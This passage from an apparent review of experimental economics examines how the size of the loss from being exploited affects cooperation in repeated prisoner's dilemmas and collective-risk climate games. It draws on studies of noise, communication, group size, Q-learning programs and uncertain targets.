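- If the partner plans to start in round 7, switching gains the player g.
- If the partner plans to start later, switching costs the player 1, the value of another round of mutual cooperation.

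If the partner starts defecting before round 6, the switch makes no difference. Suppose 20 per cent of partners plan to start in round 6, 20 per cent in round 7 and the rest later. With the easier payoffs, the expected gain from switching is 0.2 × 1.42 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.48, and the expected loss is 0.6, so the player should keep to the plan. With the harder payoffs, the expected gain is 1.07 and the expected loss is still 0.6, so the player should switch. A larger loss therefore makes cooperation break down sooner when players expect others to defect just before they do.

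Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and used it to simulate play over a much longer period. In the easier eight-round game, more than 80 per cent could still open with cooperation after long practice, although the rate was still falling slowly after 1,000 supergames. In the other three games, the rate soon fell below 10 per cent. When the researchers gave the simulated players from the easier eight-round game the harder payoffs, cooperation fell below 10 per cent within 50 supergames. The difference therefore came from the payoffs, not from the people who played each game.

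### Noisy games and the Payback strategy

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, reports an experiment that seemed to contradict the theory of strategic uncertainty. Participants played donation games, and in the main treatments a computer reversed each move with a probability of one eighth. Players knew when their own move had been reversed but not when their partner's had, so they could not tell whether a partner had defected on purpose. The continuation probability was 0.875, and the benefit of a gift was between 1.5 and 4 times its cost.

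The table shows first-round cooperation in the last four supergames, and two versions of the basin of Always Defect.

| Benefit ÷ cost | g and ℓ | Cooperated | Basin against tit for tat | Basin against Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 54% | Above 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 2.5 | 0.67 | 79% | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 76% | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Tit for tat becomes risk dominant between the second and third rows, where its basin falls below one half. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore expected cooperation to rise most there, but it rose most between the first and second rows. They concluded that risk dominance has, at best, limited power to predict cooperation in noisy games.

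Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022), in *It's Payback Time*, replied that tit for tat was the wrong strategy to consider, because a single accident sets off a run of retaliation. They proposed a strategy they call Payback, in which the player who defected makes amends by cooperating in the next round while the partner defects. Both then return to cooperation. For example, a shop that cut its price by mistake would raise its price again the following month and let its rival undercut it once.

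Payback becomes risk dominant between the first and second rows, which is also where cooperation rose most. It also earns more in noisy games. When the benefit is twice the cost, two Payback players can expect 12.9 points each over a supergame, two tit-for-tat players 10.2, and two Grim players 6.5.

A larger loss ℓ makes cheating less attractive under Payback, but it also makes the penalty harder to accept. Without noise, a player gains nothing by defecting once and then making amends if δ is at least g/(1 + ℓ), the same threshold as for tit for tat. The defector must also be willing to make amends, which means giving up ℓ now instead of putting it off, and this requires a δ of at least ℓ/(1 + ℓ).

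The reply removes the apparent contradiction, but it is weak evidence for the theory because Bigoni and colleagues proposed Payback after the results were known, and they estimate that only 7 to 15 per cent of subjects in the noisy games used it. The contradiction was also milder than it looked. The basin against tit for tat shrinks most between the first and second rows, from above 1 to 0.52. Even without Payback, someone who expected cooperation to rise steadily as the basin shrinks would have correctly predicted where the largest increase occurred.

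In the noisy games in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment where cooperation was an equilibrium, subjects still cooperated 63 to 77 per cent of the time right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without noise. How they behaved after further defections depended on the payoffs. When g and ℓ were both 1, an estimated 53 per cent of subjects followed Grim or a slower version of it that waits for two or three bad rounds in a row before defecting for good. When g and ℓ were both 0.33, only 20 per cent did, and about half used strategies that punish for a round or two and then forgive. This difference fits Spagnolo and Blonski's claim that people can be more forgiving when cooperation is less risky. But g and ℓ are always equal in these donation games, so either the smaller gain or the smaller loss could explain it.

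## Whether doubt about the partner is what makes the loss matter

Doubt about the partner is only one possible reason why a larger loss reduces cooperation in repeated games. Suppose a shop owner gives up a price agreement because a rival's price cut would now cost the owner more. The owner may doubt that the rival will keep to the agreement and refuse to take the risk. The owner may also resent being exploited, apart from losing money. Or the owner may have no view of the rival and simply have stopped doing something that went badly last time.

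If doubt about the partner is the reason, the size of the loss should stop mattering once the owner knows that the rival will never be the first to cut prices, and more doubt should mean less cooperation. The same two predictions follow if the reason is resentment, because a partner who is certain to cooperate cannot exploit anyone. To tell doubt and resentment apart, researchers would have to compare a human partner with a machine that is just as likely to defect. If players instead learn by trial and error, information about the partner should make no difference, and the loss should matter only to players who have already suffered it, so its effect should be absent at first and grow with practice.

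### A partner who never defects first

Duffy and colleagues removed doubt about the partner by having people play the running example against a computer that followed Grim. The players had to pass a quiz on what this meant, and before each choice the screen showed the computer's next move. They had no reason to fear that the computer would defect first and little reason to care about its earnings. To earn the most on average, they should have cooperated in every round when δ was above 0.5 and defected in every round when it was below.

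Each person played 24 supergames, four at each of six values of δ. The first two samples, 100 students and 149 online workers, mostly faced low values, while a later sample of 101 students mostly faced high ones. The table shows cooperation in the first round.

| δ | Students | Online workers | Students, longer games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| 0.4 | Over half | Over half | Nearly half |
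| 0.67 | | | 70% |
| 0.7 | 76% | 74% | |
| 0.85 | | | 78% |

Duffy and colleagues use Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates to calculate that people with 25 supergames of practice against other people would cooperate 16 per cent of the time at a δ of 0.1 and 63 per cent at 0.7. The students who faced the computer responded more strongly to δ, and at 0.7 they cooperated 13 percentage points more often. Doubt about the partner may therefore partly explain why people don't cooperate more in ordinary experiments. It cannot be the full explanation, because about a quarter of the students still started by defecting at 0.7, when cooperating was both safe and more profitable.

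Many of these choices were probably mistakes. Only 2 of the 100 students, 1 of the 149 workers and 3 of the 101 later students made the best choice in every round. Even in the second half of the session, the first group of students chose wrongly about a third of the time, and the workers slightly more often. People who did well on a test of careful reasoning responded more to δ. Researchers therefore cannot assume that fear of the partner is the cause when someone defects on a human partner in a favourable game.

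The experiment did not vary the loss, because S was always 15. A player could receive S only by cooperating after already defecting, so lowering it should not change the choices of anyone who understands the game. Repeating the experiment with a lower S would be a direct test, because if people then cooperated less, doubt about the partner could not be the reason.

In 1993, James Andreoni and John Miller varied how much doubt subjects had about their partners. According to Duffy and colleagues, the subjects played games of known length and knew the chance that their partner was a program playing tit for tat. They cooperated more as that chance rose.

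### Second movers risk nothing

Doubt also disappears for a player who sees the partner's move before choosing. In *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022) reused the eight payoff tables from their one-shot experiments but had the players move in turn. The 106 online workers who finished stated what they would do as first mover and how, as second mover, they would respond to each possible choice by the first mover.

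A second mover whose partner has cooperated receives R or T, never S. If the second mover defects, the partner receives S. The table gives the percentage of people who would cooperate if their partner cooperated and defect if their partner defected.

| T and P | Higher S | Lower S |
|---|---|---|
| 600 and 200 | 36% | 43% |
| 800 and 200 | 33% | 39% |
| 600 and 400 | 44% | 48% |
| 800 and 400 | 27% | 35% |

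Lowering S increased this kind of cooperation in all four rows, by 6 percentage points on average. None of the differences is significant by itself, but the effect is significant in a regression on all eight games. Raising T reduced cooperation by 9 points on average. Both results fit the models of altruism and inequity aversion.

When both players choose at once, a lower S can push people in opposite directions. Those who expect the partner to defect have more to fear, while those who expect cooperation have a stronger reason not to exploit the partner. This may be why lowering S reduced cooperation by only 1 to 3 points when people played the same eight games simultaneously. Some people may therefore worry about the loss even though the overall effect of S is small.

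In a repeated game with alternating moves, the first mover still risks the loss but has less to gain by defecting. A partner who plays Grim responds by defecting in the same round, so the first mover never receives T. Always defecting therefore earns nothing against either type of partner, while cooperating earns 1/(1 − δ) against Grim and loses ℓ against a partner who always defects. With g and ℓ at 1 and δ at 0.75, the first mover should cooperate if the partner is at least 20 per cent likely to play Grim, compared with 33 per cent when both move at once.

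Martínez-Martínez and Normann report that two teams (Ghidoni and Suetens, and Kartal and Müller) worked out how the order of moves changes strategic uncertainty and confirmed the effects in experiments. But taking turns removes the first mover's gain as well as the second mover's risk, so comparing it with simultaneous play cannot isolate the effect of the loss.

### Talking before playing

*Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andres, 2023) varied both the loss and doubt about the partner. T was 100, R was 90 and P was 80, while S was either 70 or 0, so the gain was 1 in both games and the loss was 1 or 8, as in Spagnolo and colleagues' clearest comparison. In half of the treatments, partners could chat freely for 60 seconds before each supergame. The 132 students played five supergames with a δ of 0.75 and had a new partner in each. In the first and last supergames,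 they also stated how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate.

| Chat | Loss | Cooperated, first supergame | Cooperated, last supergame | Average belief, first | Average belief, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 53% | 53% | 55% | 41% |
| No | 8 | 36% | 19% | 35% | 16% |
| Yes | 1 | 90% | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| Yes | 8 | 87% | 70% | 85% | 68% |

Over all five supergames, the larger loss lowered first-round cooperation from 51 to 22 per cent without chat, and from 97 to 78 per cent with it. The results without chat strengthen Spagnolo and colleagues' evidence on large losses, because Andres tested a loss of 8 on 42 people in seven separate groups rather than in one session.

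The effect of the loss was about 10 points smaller with chat, as one would expect if chat reduces doubt without removing it. With the larger loss, cooperation is worthwhile only if a player is at least 80 per cent confident that the partner will cooperate. Players who chatted were 85 per cent confident on average at the start, and they cooperated almost as often as those with the smaller loss. By the last supergame, their average confidence was below 80 per cent and fewer of them cooperated. With the smaller loss, where 33 per cent confidence is enough, everyone who had chatted was cooperating by then.

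Trial and error could explain why the effect of the loss grew with practice, but it can't explain people's beliefs in the first supergame. Among people who could not chat, those facing the larger loss expected less cooperation before they had seen any results. They seem to have reasoned that the loss would deter their partners. However, Andres asked for these beliefs just after people had chosen and did not pay them for accuracy, so some may have adjusted their beliefs to fit their choice.

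Besides giving players information, chat may make those who promise to cooperate feel bound by their promise. Kartal and Müller explain the benefits of communication by preferences rather than beliefs. Still, the chats themselves suggest that doubt was at least part of the problem. Andres used an algorithm to sort all 150 chats into two clusters by content. One consisted mainly of friendly agreements to cooperate. In the other, partners discussed both options and used words such as "risk" and "trust".

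### More partners, more doubt

Larger groups should create more doubt, because one defector is enough to end cooperation when everyone plays Grim. If each of the others is 90 per cent likely to play it, and they choose independently, the chance that all of them do is 90 per cent in a pair but only 43 per cent in a group of nine. With g and ℓ equal, cooperating in the first round costs ℓ whatever the others do, and it pays off later only if all of them play Grim. A player should therefore cooperate if

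p^(N − 1) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ ℓ,

where N is the size of the group and p is the chance that any one of the others plays Grim. With ℓ at 1 and δ at 0.75, p must be at least 0.33 in a pair and 0.87 in a group of nine.

In most experiments, adding players also changes the payoffs. Martínez-Martínez and Normann avoided this in three games by making each player's earnings depend on the share of the others who cooperated. Group size then did not affect what a player earned by defecting alone, by cooperating alone, or when everyone made the same choice. It therefore did not affect the δ needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium either.

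| Game | T | R | P | S | g | ℓ | Equilibrium threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 18 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Defensive | 18 | 14 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Offensive | 22 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |

About 70 students played 21 supergames in groups of two, three, four, six or nine. They could change their move at any moment, and a supergame lasted a minute on average. They cooperated 57 per cent of the time in pairs and 13 per cent in groups of nine, and the rate fell with each increase in group size. The equilibrium threshold cannot explain this decline, because it was the same for every group size.

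The neutral and defensive games differ only in S. Raising the loss from 1 to 2 lowered cooperation by an estimated 9 percentage points, averaged over the group sizes. The same people played both games in the same sessions, which makes this valuable evidence about losses of ordinary size. Raising the gain from 1 to 2 had a similar effect, lowering cooperation by 12 points.

The gap in cooperation between the neutral and defensive games narrowed as groups grew, because each extra member reduced cooperation by 3.4 points in the neutral game but by only 1.7 in the defensive one. If more doubt made people worry more about the loss, the larger loss might instead be expected to reduce cooperation most in large groups. Martínez-Martínez and Normann had predicted the narrowing, because large groups have little cooperation left to lose.

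Larger groups differ from pairs in more than doubt about the partner. In a pair, punishing a defector hurts nobody else, but in a larger group the punishment also falls on those who cooperated. Players could see how many others were cooperating but not who had defected. Players may also learn by trial and error, and someone who tries cooperating in a group of nine will rarely see a benefit. Between the first seven supergames and the last seven, cooperation rose by 29 points in pairs and 45 in groups of three, but did not rise in larger groups.

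Another of their treatments is harder to reconcile with the idea that fear of a large loss keeps people from cooperating. Players could choose any level of cooperation from none to full, which let them start with a small risk and increase it if the others followed. They cooperated much less than players with only two options. Too few were willing to raise their own level first and wait for the others.

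Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, independently studied groups of two, four and ten. In their games, the others' cooperation helped a player only if all of them cooperated, much as one low price can ruin a cartel. They compared two ways a player might think about the others. A player who sees them as independent should become more pessimistic as the group grows, whereas one who expects them all to behave alike should treat them as a single partner, so group size should not matter. Martínez-Martínez and Normann report that the two experiments found similar effects of group size, and that communication helped the groups in Boczoń and colleagues' experiment overcome the uncertainty. The gain and the loss were equal in all of those games, so either could have made the uncertainty matter.

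### Grouping people by how prosocial they are

The role of preferences is easier to see when people with similar preferences play together. In *Social Preferences under the Shadow of the Future*, Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2023) first had people play a one-shot game with alternating moves. They classed those who would return a partner's cooperation as prosocial (44 per cent) and those who would exploit it as selfish (56 per cent). Participants then played 20 supergames with changing partners in groups of about ten. The payoffs were T = 25, R = 15, P = 10 and S = 0 euros, so g and ℓ were both 2. Their experiments had 1,074 participants in total.

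| δ | Told who was in the group? | Prosocial groups | Selfish groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Yes | 72% | 18% |
| 0.6 | No | 68% | 22% |
| 0.8 | Yes | 85% | 40% |

At a δ of 0.6, below the threshold of 0.67 that selfish players need to sustain cooperation, prosocial groups cooperated in the first round four times as often as selfish groups. At 0.8, which is above the threshold, selfish groups cooperated in the first round more than twice as often as they did at 0.6, but still less than half as often as prosocial groups.

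Concern for others therefore matters even when self-interest could sustain cooperation. But prosocial people also needed partners who would cooperate. In groups that mixed prosocial and selfish people, cooperation started at an intermediate level and fell almost to the level of the selfish groups. Telling people who was in their group made little difference, perhaps because they soon found out by playing.

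The loss was 2 throughout, so these results do not show that dislike of exploitation explains its effect. The method sorted people by whether they would exploit a cooperator, not by how much they minded being exploited. The two types hardly differed in how much they minded, since 93 per cent of all participants chose to defect if the partner defected. Varying S within prosocial and selfish groups would show whether one type reacts more to the loss.

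### Programs that learn by trial and error

Computer programs can show what happens when players have no beliefs about the partner. Economists often use Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. The program stores a score for each move in each situation, such as cooperating after both players cooperated. After every round, it adjusts the score of the move just made towards the payoff received plus δ times the best score available in the new situation. It usually picks the move with the highest score, but occasionally picks one at random.

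The loss affects such a program only through experience. Whenever the program cooperates and its partner defects, it receives S and its score for cooperating falls. A lower S makes the score fall further, so the program needs more good results to restore it.

Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran pairs of these programs on 150,000 combinations of payoffs, δ and learning settings, with 100 games of a million rounds for each combination. The programs remembered only the previous round. Whether they learned to cooperate depended on S as well as the other payoffs, and the basin of Always Defect predicted cooperation less well than a related measure Schaefer proposed.

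Besides the size of the basin, Schaefer's measure includes how strongly the payoffs pull a population towards cooperation and towards defection. For people, Schaefer sets the threshold for cooperation where the pull towards cooperation is δ/(1 − δ) times the pull towards defection. With g at 1 and δ at 0.75, that threshold is a loss of about 1.3, whereas cooperation is risk dominant for any loss up to 2.

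Schaefer then compared the programs with people in the 24 treatments from Dal Bó and Fréchette's data where cooperation could be an equilibrium. The correlation between the programs' cooperation and that of experienced people was above 0.8. The two measures disagreed about only one treatment, where fewer than half of the people cooperated, as Schaefer's stricter measure predicted.

A player can therefore respond to the loss without forming any belief about the partner, so lower cooperation at a larger loss is not by itself evidence of doubt. But a high correlation does not show that people learn as these programs do, because any players who cooperate more when cooperation has a higher payoff will produce similar rankings of games. The programs also had a million rounds to learn from, while Andres's subjects responded to the loss within five supergames. And a Q-learning program cannot use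 a promise or a description of its partner, both of which seem to change what people do.

Kasberger and colleagues compared people with Q-learning programs, using the three payoff tables from Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment (R at 32, 40 or 48) and four values of δ (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95). Earlier experiments had used the two highest values of δ only with R at 32, so the team ran new laboratory sessions for the missing combinations. With the standard learning settings, people cooperated more than the programs in all twelve treatments, and significantly more in eight. The programs never cooperated when R and δ were both low, although some people did.

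That difference was largest where cooperation was risky or could not be an equilibrium. If worry about the partner makes people more cautious than simple learners, they should have cooperated less than the learners, especially in these games, but they cooperated more. Something else, such as concern for the partner or optimism, must have offset any extra caution. The comparison also depends on the settings, since programs that made more random moves cooperated more than people when R and δ were both very high.

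People and programs also cooperated in different ways. Both used tit for tat, but programs that always faced the same partner hardly ever learned Grim, which people often use. Many of these programs instead learned to cooperate only if both players had made the same move in the previous round. Others cooperated only after both had defected, so pairs of them alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched the programs within larger groups, as experimenters do with people, Grim became common. Part of the difference in strategies may therefore come from how often partners change rather than from whether the players hold beliefs. The experiment provides less evidence about the loss itself, because only R and δ varied.

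## When the loss falls on mutual defection

A larger loss can also encourage cooperation, depending on who bears it. Suppose a price war would now nearly ruin both shops that have agreed not to cut their prices. This lowers P and leaves S unchanged, which reduces both the gain, g, and the loss, ℓ.

### Lowering P and lowering S in the same game

The table uses Hamilton and Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0) as the baseline for comparison and keeps T and R fixed.

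| P | S | g | ℓ | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Basin at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 | −3 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.09 |

Lowering S to −3 raises the risk-dominance threshold from 0.6 to 0.75, while lowering P by only half a point reduces it from 0.6 to 0.5. A lower P reduces both g and ℓ by increasing R − P, but it reduces ℓ more because it also shrinks P − S.

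In the last row, both P and S have fallen by 2. This might happen if a rival's price cut now does more damage however the shop responds. The threshold falls to 0.43 even though S is lower than in the first row. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain when a partner's defection does more harm, provided the victim cannot reduce that harm by defecting too.

### When P falls below S

If P falls to 0, the same as S, cooperating and defecting give the same payoff against a defector, and both thresholds are 0.4. If P falls below S, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Defecting is still the best reply to cooperation, but cooperating is now the best reply to defection.

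When mutual defection brings the loss, it is no longer an equilibrium, even between strangers who meet once. In the symmetric equilibrium of a single encounter, both players choose at random, each cooperating with probability 1/3 when P is −1 and 7/9 when P is −7. There are also two equilibria in which one player defects and the other cooperates, and each player prefers to be the defector. A larger loss may therefore make people more careful, or make it more tempting to look reckless so that the other player cooperates.

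In the repeated game, Grim's threat is no longer effective because a player who faces permanent defection would rather cooperate and get S than defect and get P. The players can still punish a defector by making that player cooperate from then on while the partner defects. Once S is the worst payoff they can impose, steady cooperation requires a δ of at least (T − R)/(T − S), or 0.4, and lowering P further doesn't reduce this minimum.

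### Eleven games that differ only in P

Engel and Zhurakhovska had 96 students in Bonn choose in 11 one-shot games, with P rising in equal steps from S to R. The students made all their choices before learning any results, and a random draw decided which game counted for payment. Defection rose with every step in P. As P increased, 84 of the 96 students switched at most once, from cooperating to defecting.

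In one of the games the students also guessed how many others in their session would cooperate. The average guess was 60 per cent, and 58 per cent cooperated. The more optimistic students kept cooperating up to a higher P. Engel and Zhurakhovska also tested how much each student disliked risks and losses. These measures did not predict the students' choices when taken one at a time, but did when combined with the students' beliefs and generosity.

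Gächter and colleagues object that P changes both the risk of cooperating and its benefit. That matters less here, because a real price war that became more damaging would also change both. A greater worry is that the students saw all 11 games. In Gächter and colleagues' experiments, raising T affected people only when they could compare several games, and the same may be true of P.

### Raising P or raising T by the same amount

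Friedman and Oprea varied T (14 or 18) and P (4 or 8) separately in repeated play, keeping R at 10 and S at 0. Students played for 60 seconds and then changed partners, usually 32 times in all. In some sessions they could switch moves at any moment and see their partner's switches immediately. In others they played eight rounds in the minute or made a single choice.

The table gives the median share of the minute for which both players cooperated, once play had settled. The basins come from Embrey and colleagues' formula for games of known length.

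| T | P | g | ℓ | Basin, eight rounds | Eight rounds | Continuous play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 75% | 93% |
| 18 | 4 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 50% | 89% |
| 14 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.44 | 0% | 91% |
| 18 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.57 | 0% | 81% |

With eight rounds, adding 4 to T reduced the median pair's cooperation by a third, and adding 4 to P eliminated it. The medians exaggerate the contrast, since some pairs cooperated when P was 8. An earlier version of Friedman and Oprea's paper gives averages over the whole session. Compared with the easiest game, the higher P lowered mutual cooperation by 22 percentage points and the higher T lowered it by 11. P mattered more by both measures. Raising P from 4 to 8 cuts the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection from 6 points to 2, while raising T does not change that benefit.

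In continuous play, payoffs hardly affected cooperation. Friedman and Oprea explain this by how fast people can react. Everyone knows that the minute will end, so each player has to decide when to stop cooperating. A player who stops much too early gives up R − P for most of the time that cooperation would have continued. A player who stops too late loses much less, because they soon notice that their partner has defected. Until then they lose P − S, and they also miss the chance to gain T − R by defecting first.

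The median player reacted to a defection in about 0.6 seconds, or 1 per cent of the minute. In the hardest game, a player who was still cooperating when the other defected therefore lost about 0.16 points, compared with the 10 points earned from a full minute of cooperation. When the minute was divided into eight rounds, the player had to wait an eighth of the minute to react and lost 2 points. A lower P helps cooperation because players lose more by ending it early and less when the other player defects first.

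From this argument Friedman and Oprea predicted cooperation rates of 59, 47, 0 and 0 per cent for the four eight-round games, in the order of the table. The observed rates were close to these, although the predictions relied on one family of equilibria out of many. When players chose only once, the median cooperation rate was zero in all four games.

### Losing money together

Hauk (1999), in *Multiple prisoner's dilemma games with(out) an outside option*, used payoffs of T = 7, R = 5 and S = −6, and set P at −1 in some sessions and +1 in others. Students in Barcelona played ten supergames of ten rounds each, against six opponents at once, and started with 1,000 pesetas so that they had money to lose. The table gives the share of cooperative moves and the share of pairs in which neither player ever cooperated.

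| Supergame | Cooperation, P = −1 | Cooperation, P = +1 | Pairs that only defected, P = −1 | Pairs that only defected, P = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 11% | 5% | 11% |
| 4 | 31% | 7% | 30% | 70% |
| 7 | 42% | 34% | 21% | 43% |
| 10 | 43% | 24% | 19% | 48% |

Players gradually came to cooperate when mutual defection lost them money. When it earned them a small, safe profit instead, most pairs soon got stuck in it, and nearly half were still defecting at the end.

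Hauk attributes much of the difference to the sign of P, arguing that people dislike losses and take risks to avoid them. But raising P from −1 to +1 also raises g from 0.33 to 0.5 and ℓ from 0.83 to 1.75. A player stuck in mutual defection might cooperate first, hoping the partner will follow in the next round. In Hauk's calculation, which doesn't involve any special dislike of losses, this is worthwhile if the partner is at least 21 per cent likely to follow when P is −1, and at least 40 per cent likely when P is +1.

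To show that the sign of P also matters, Hauk compares the results with Rapoport and Chammah's. In their experiments, which all had a negative P, cooperation was 2 to 18 points lower in games with a K of about 0.3 than in games with a K of 0.5. In Hauk's, cooperation was 8 to 24 points lower, depending on the supergame, when K fell from 0.46 to 0.31. The ranges overlap a good deal, and the experiments differed in many other ways.

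Each version also had only three groups of seven students, and cooperation varied widely between groups. In the last five supergames, one of the groups with P at +1 cooperated more than one of the groups with P at −1. Players in the +1 sessions could also refuse to play a round and get 0. Hauk argues that this should have helped cooperation, since refusing is a harsher punishment than defecting when P is positive. If so, the true effect of P is larger than the difference in the table, but the option to refuse makes it hard to isolate that effect.

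A third set of sessions kept P at −1 but let players refuse to play a round and receive 0 instead, so they could avoid the loss from mutual defection. Those who played cooperated more, 55 per cent of the time in the last supergame compared with 43 per cent without the option. However, players learned to shut out anyone who had defected. By the last supergame, only 32 per cent of all possible pairs managed at least four cooperative rounds in a row, compared with 56 per cent of pairs who could not leave. Some pairs without the option seem to have cooperated because they had to keep playing together.

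### Groups that lose everything if they miss a target

Climate change is the usual example of a loss that falls on a whole group for failing to cooperate. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues modelled it in an experiment, now called the collective-risk game. Six players each receive 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund, which has to reach 120 euros by the end. If it does, the players keep whatever they have not contributed. If it doesn't, they have a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing that too, depending on the session. Contributions are never refunded, but those of successful groups paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

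An equal share of the target is 20 euros each. Suppose a player expects the other five to contribute 100 euros between them. Giving 20 secures the target and leaves the player with 20. Giving nothing means that the group fails, and the player keeps 40 euros with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of loss. Contributing therefore pays if

20 ≥ 40(1 − p),

which means that p must be at least one half. If the others give nothing, no single player can reach the target, and the best reply is to give nothing as well.

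When p is above one half, the game is thus no longer a prisoner's dilemma. A player who free-rides on five contributors brings the loss down on everyone, including themselves, so there is no temptation to defect as long as every share is needed. What remains is doubt about the others. Let q be the chance that the other five do their part, and suppose that otherwise they give nothing. A player who gives 20 to a group that fails can expect to keep 20(1 − p), so contributing pays if

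20q + 20(1 − p)(1 − q) ≥ 40(1 − p),

or q ≥ (1 − p)/p.

| Risk of loss | Average kept if all give 20 | Average kept if nobody gives | Confidence needed | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 euros | 4 euros | 11% | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 20 euros | 20 euros | 100% | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 20 euros | 36 euros | Never worthwhile | 0 of 10 |

A higher risk makes failure worse for everybody, but it also reduces how much a lone contributor loses relative to a free-rider. If the group fails, someone who gave 20 euros expects to earn 18 euros less than a free-rider when the risk is 10 per cent, but only 2 euros less when it is 90 per cent, because the free-rider will probably lose the money too. Lowering P towards S has the same two effects in the two-player game.

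Half of the groups still failed at the highest risk, even though players should have needed only a little confidence in one another. The 11 per cent is a stricter requirement than it looks, because it is the chance that all five of the others do their part. If they decide independently, each must be at least 64 per cent likely to do so. Playing in rounds makes success harder, because nobody can give more than 4 euros in a round and a group that falls behind early needs nearly everyone to give the maximum later.

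Other researchers have repeated the game in many forms, and groups usually succeed more often when the risk is higher. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports an exact repetition of the 90 per cent version, as well as sessions in which players started with between 20 and 60 euros. Poorer players contributed a larger share of their money than richer ones. In *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, groups in the control condition contributed an average of 121.88 tokens towards a target of 120. Adding a background risk changed the average by less than a token. An average so close to the target shows that groups aimed for it and rarely gave more than they had to, but some groups may have just missed it.

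*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes groups of three different sizes whose members faced a 50 per cent risk of losing all their remaining money if the group missed the target. Groups did better when members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Committed free-riders ignored the messages, but prosocial players became more willing to keep contributing after the group fell behind.

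*Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* uses data from two Spanish experiments in which groups of six played one round of the game a day for 28 days. Each member received 100 points a day, and the group had to spend 300 to avert that day's disaster. A fair share is half of each player's points, as in the original game, so contributing is again worthwhile only if the risk is at least one half. Unlike Milinski and colleagues' groups, which faced the disaster only once, these players could learn from each day's result before the next round.

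### An uncertain loss and an unknown target

Real groups seldom know exactly how bad a disaster would be or what it would take to prevent it. In the collective-risk game, not knowing the size of the loss makes little difference if its average stays the same. A risk-neutral player who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 80 or 100 per cent should act as if it were 90. The experiments in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* support this. Groups were almost certain to avoid a known threshold even when its impact was uncertain, but cooperation collapsed when the location of the threshold was uncertain.

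An unknown target brings back the temptation to free-ride and so makes the game a social dilemma again. Suppose that in Milinski and colleagues' game, with a 90 per cent risk, the target could be anything from 80 to 160 euros with equal probability, so that the average is still 120. No contribution is now certain to be decisive. One more euro raises the chance of success by 1 in 80, which benefits all six players, but only the contributor pays it. If players ignore the benefit to the others, each gives about 16 euros, and the group has a 19 per cent chance of reaching the target. Each player then keeps 6.50 euros on average. If everyone gave 26 euros, they would almost certainly succeed and keep about 13.40 each.

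A narrower range can restore the coordination game. If the target is known to lie within 8 euros of 120, a player who expects the others to give enough for the highest possible target does best to give a full share. If it can lie 9 euros away, the player does better to give slightly less and risk missing the target. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) derived a similar dividing line for their own game and tested it in the laboratory in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Groups often succeeded when the uncertainty was just below the line and nearly always failed when it was above it.

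Players in those experiments at least knew how likely each possible target was. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) compares this with ambiguity, where players do not know the probabilities, and finds that ambiguity does even more harm. Wishful thinking may contribute, since in earlier experiments on shared resources, people who were less sure how much there was tended to overestimate it and took too much. But in the calculation above, free-riding is enough to make the group fail without any such bias.

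Better information should therefore help, but only if it is precise. When an early-warning signal narrowed the target to within 10 per cent, groups cooperated more and avoided catastrophe more often, though not reliably. A signal accurate to within 30 per cent did not help. Hurlstone, White and Newell point out in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* that the Paris Agreement has two limits, 1.5 and 2 degrees of warming, because nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies.

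Uncertainty about the deadline has a different effect, since a player who waits for others may run out of time. In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, players who did not know which round would be last contributed earlier and responded more to what others gave. They also shared the burden less equally.

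## Whether losses below zero count for more

If a slump lowers all four of a shop owner's payoffs by the same amount, g and ℓ stay the same. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data, adding a constant to every payoff had no significant effect on cooperation. But the owner may still behave differently when choosing between a small and a large loss than when choosing between a small and a large profit.

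Ispano and Schwardmann (2017), in *Cooperating over losses and competing over gains*, cite evidence that firms compete less fiercely on price in downturns, and that governments reach agreements more readily when they stand to lose something. These cases can't show that falling below zero is the reason, because a slump also changes other things. For example, when customers are few, undercutting a rival wins little extra business, so firms are less tempted to do so.

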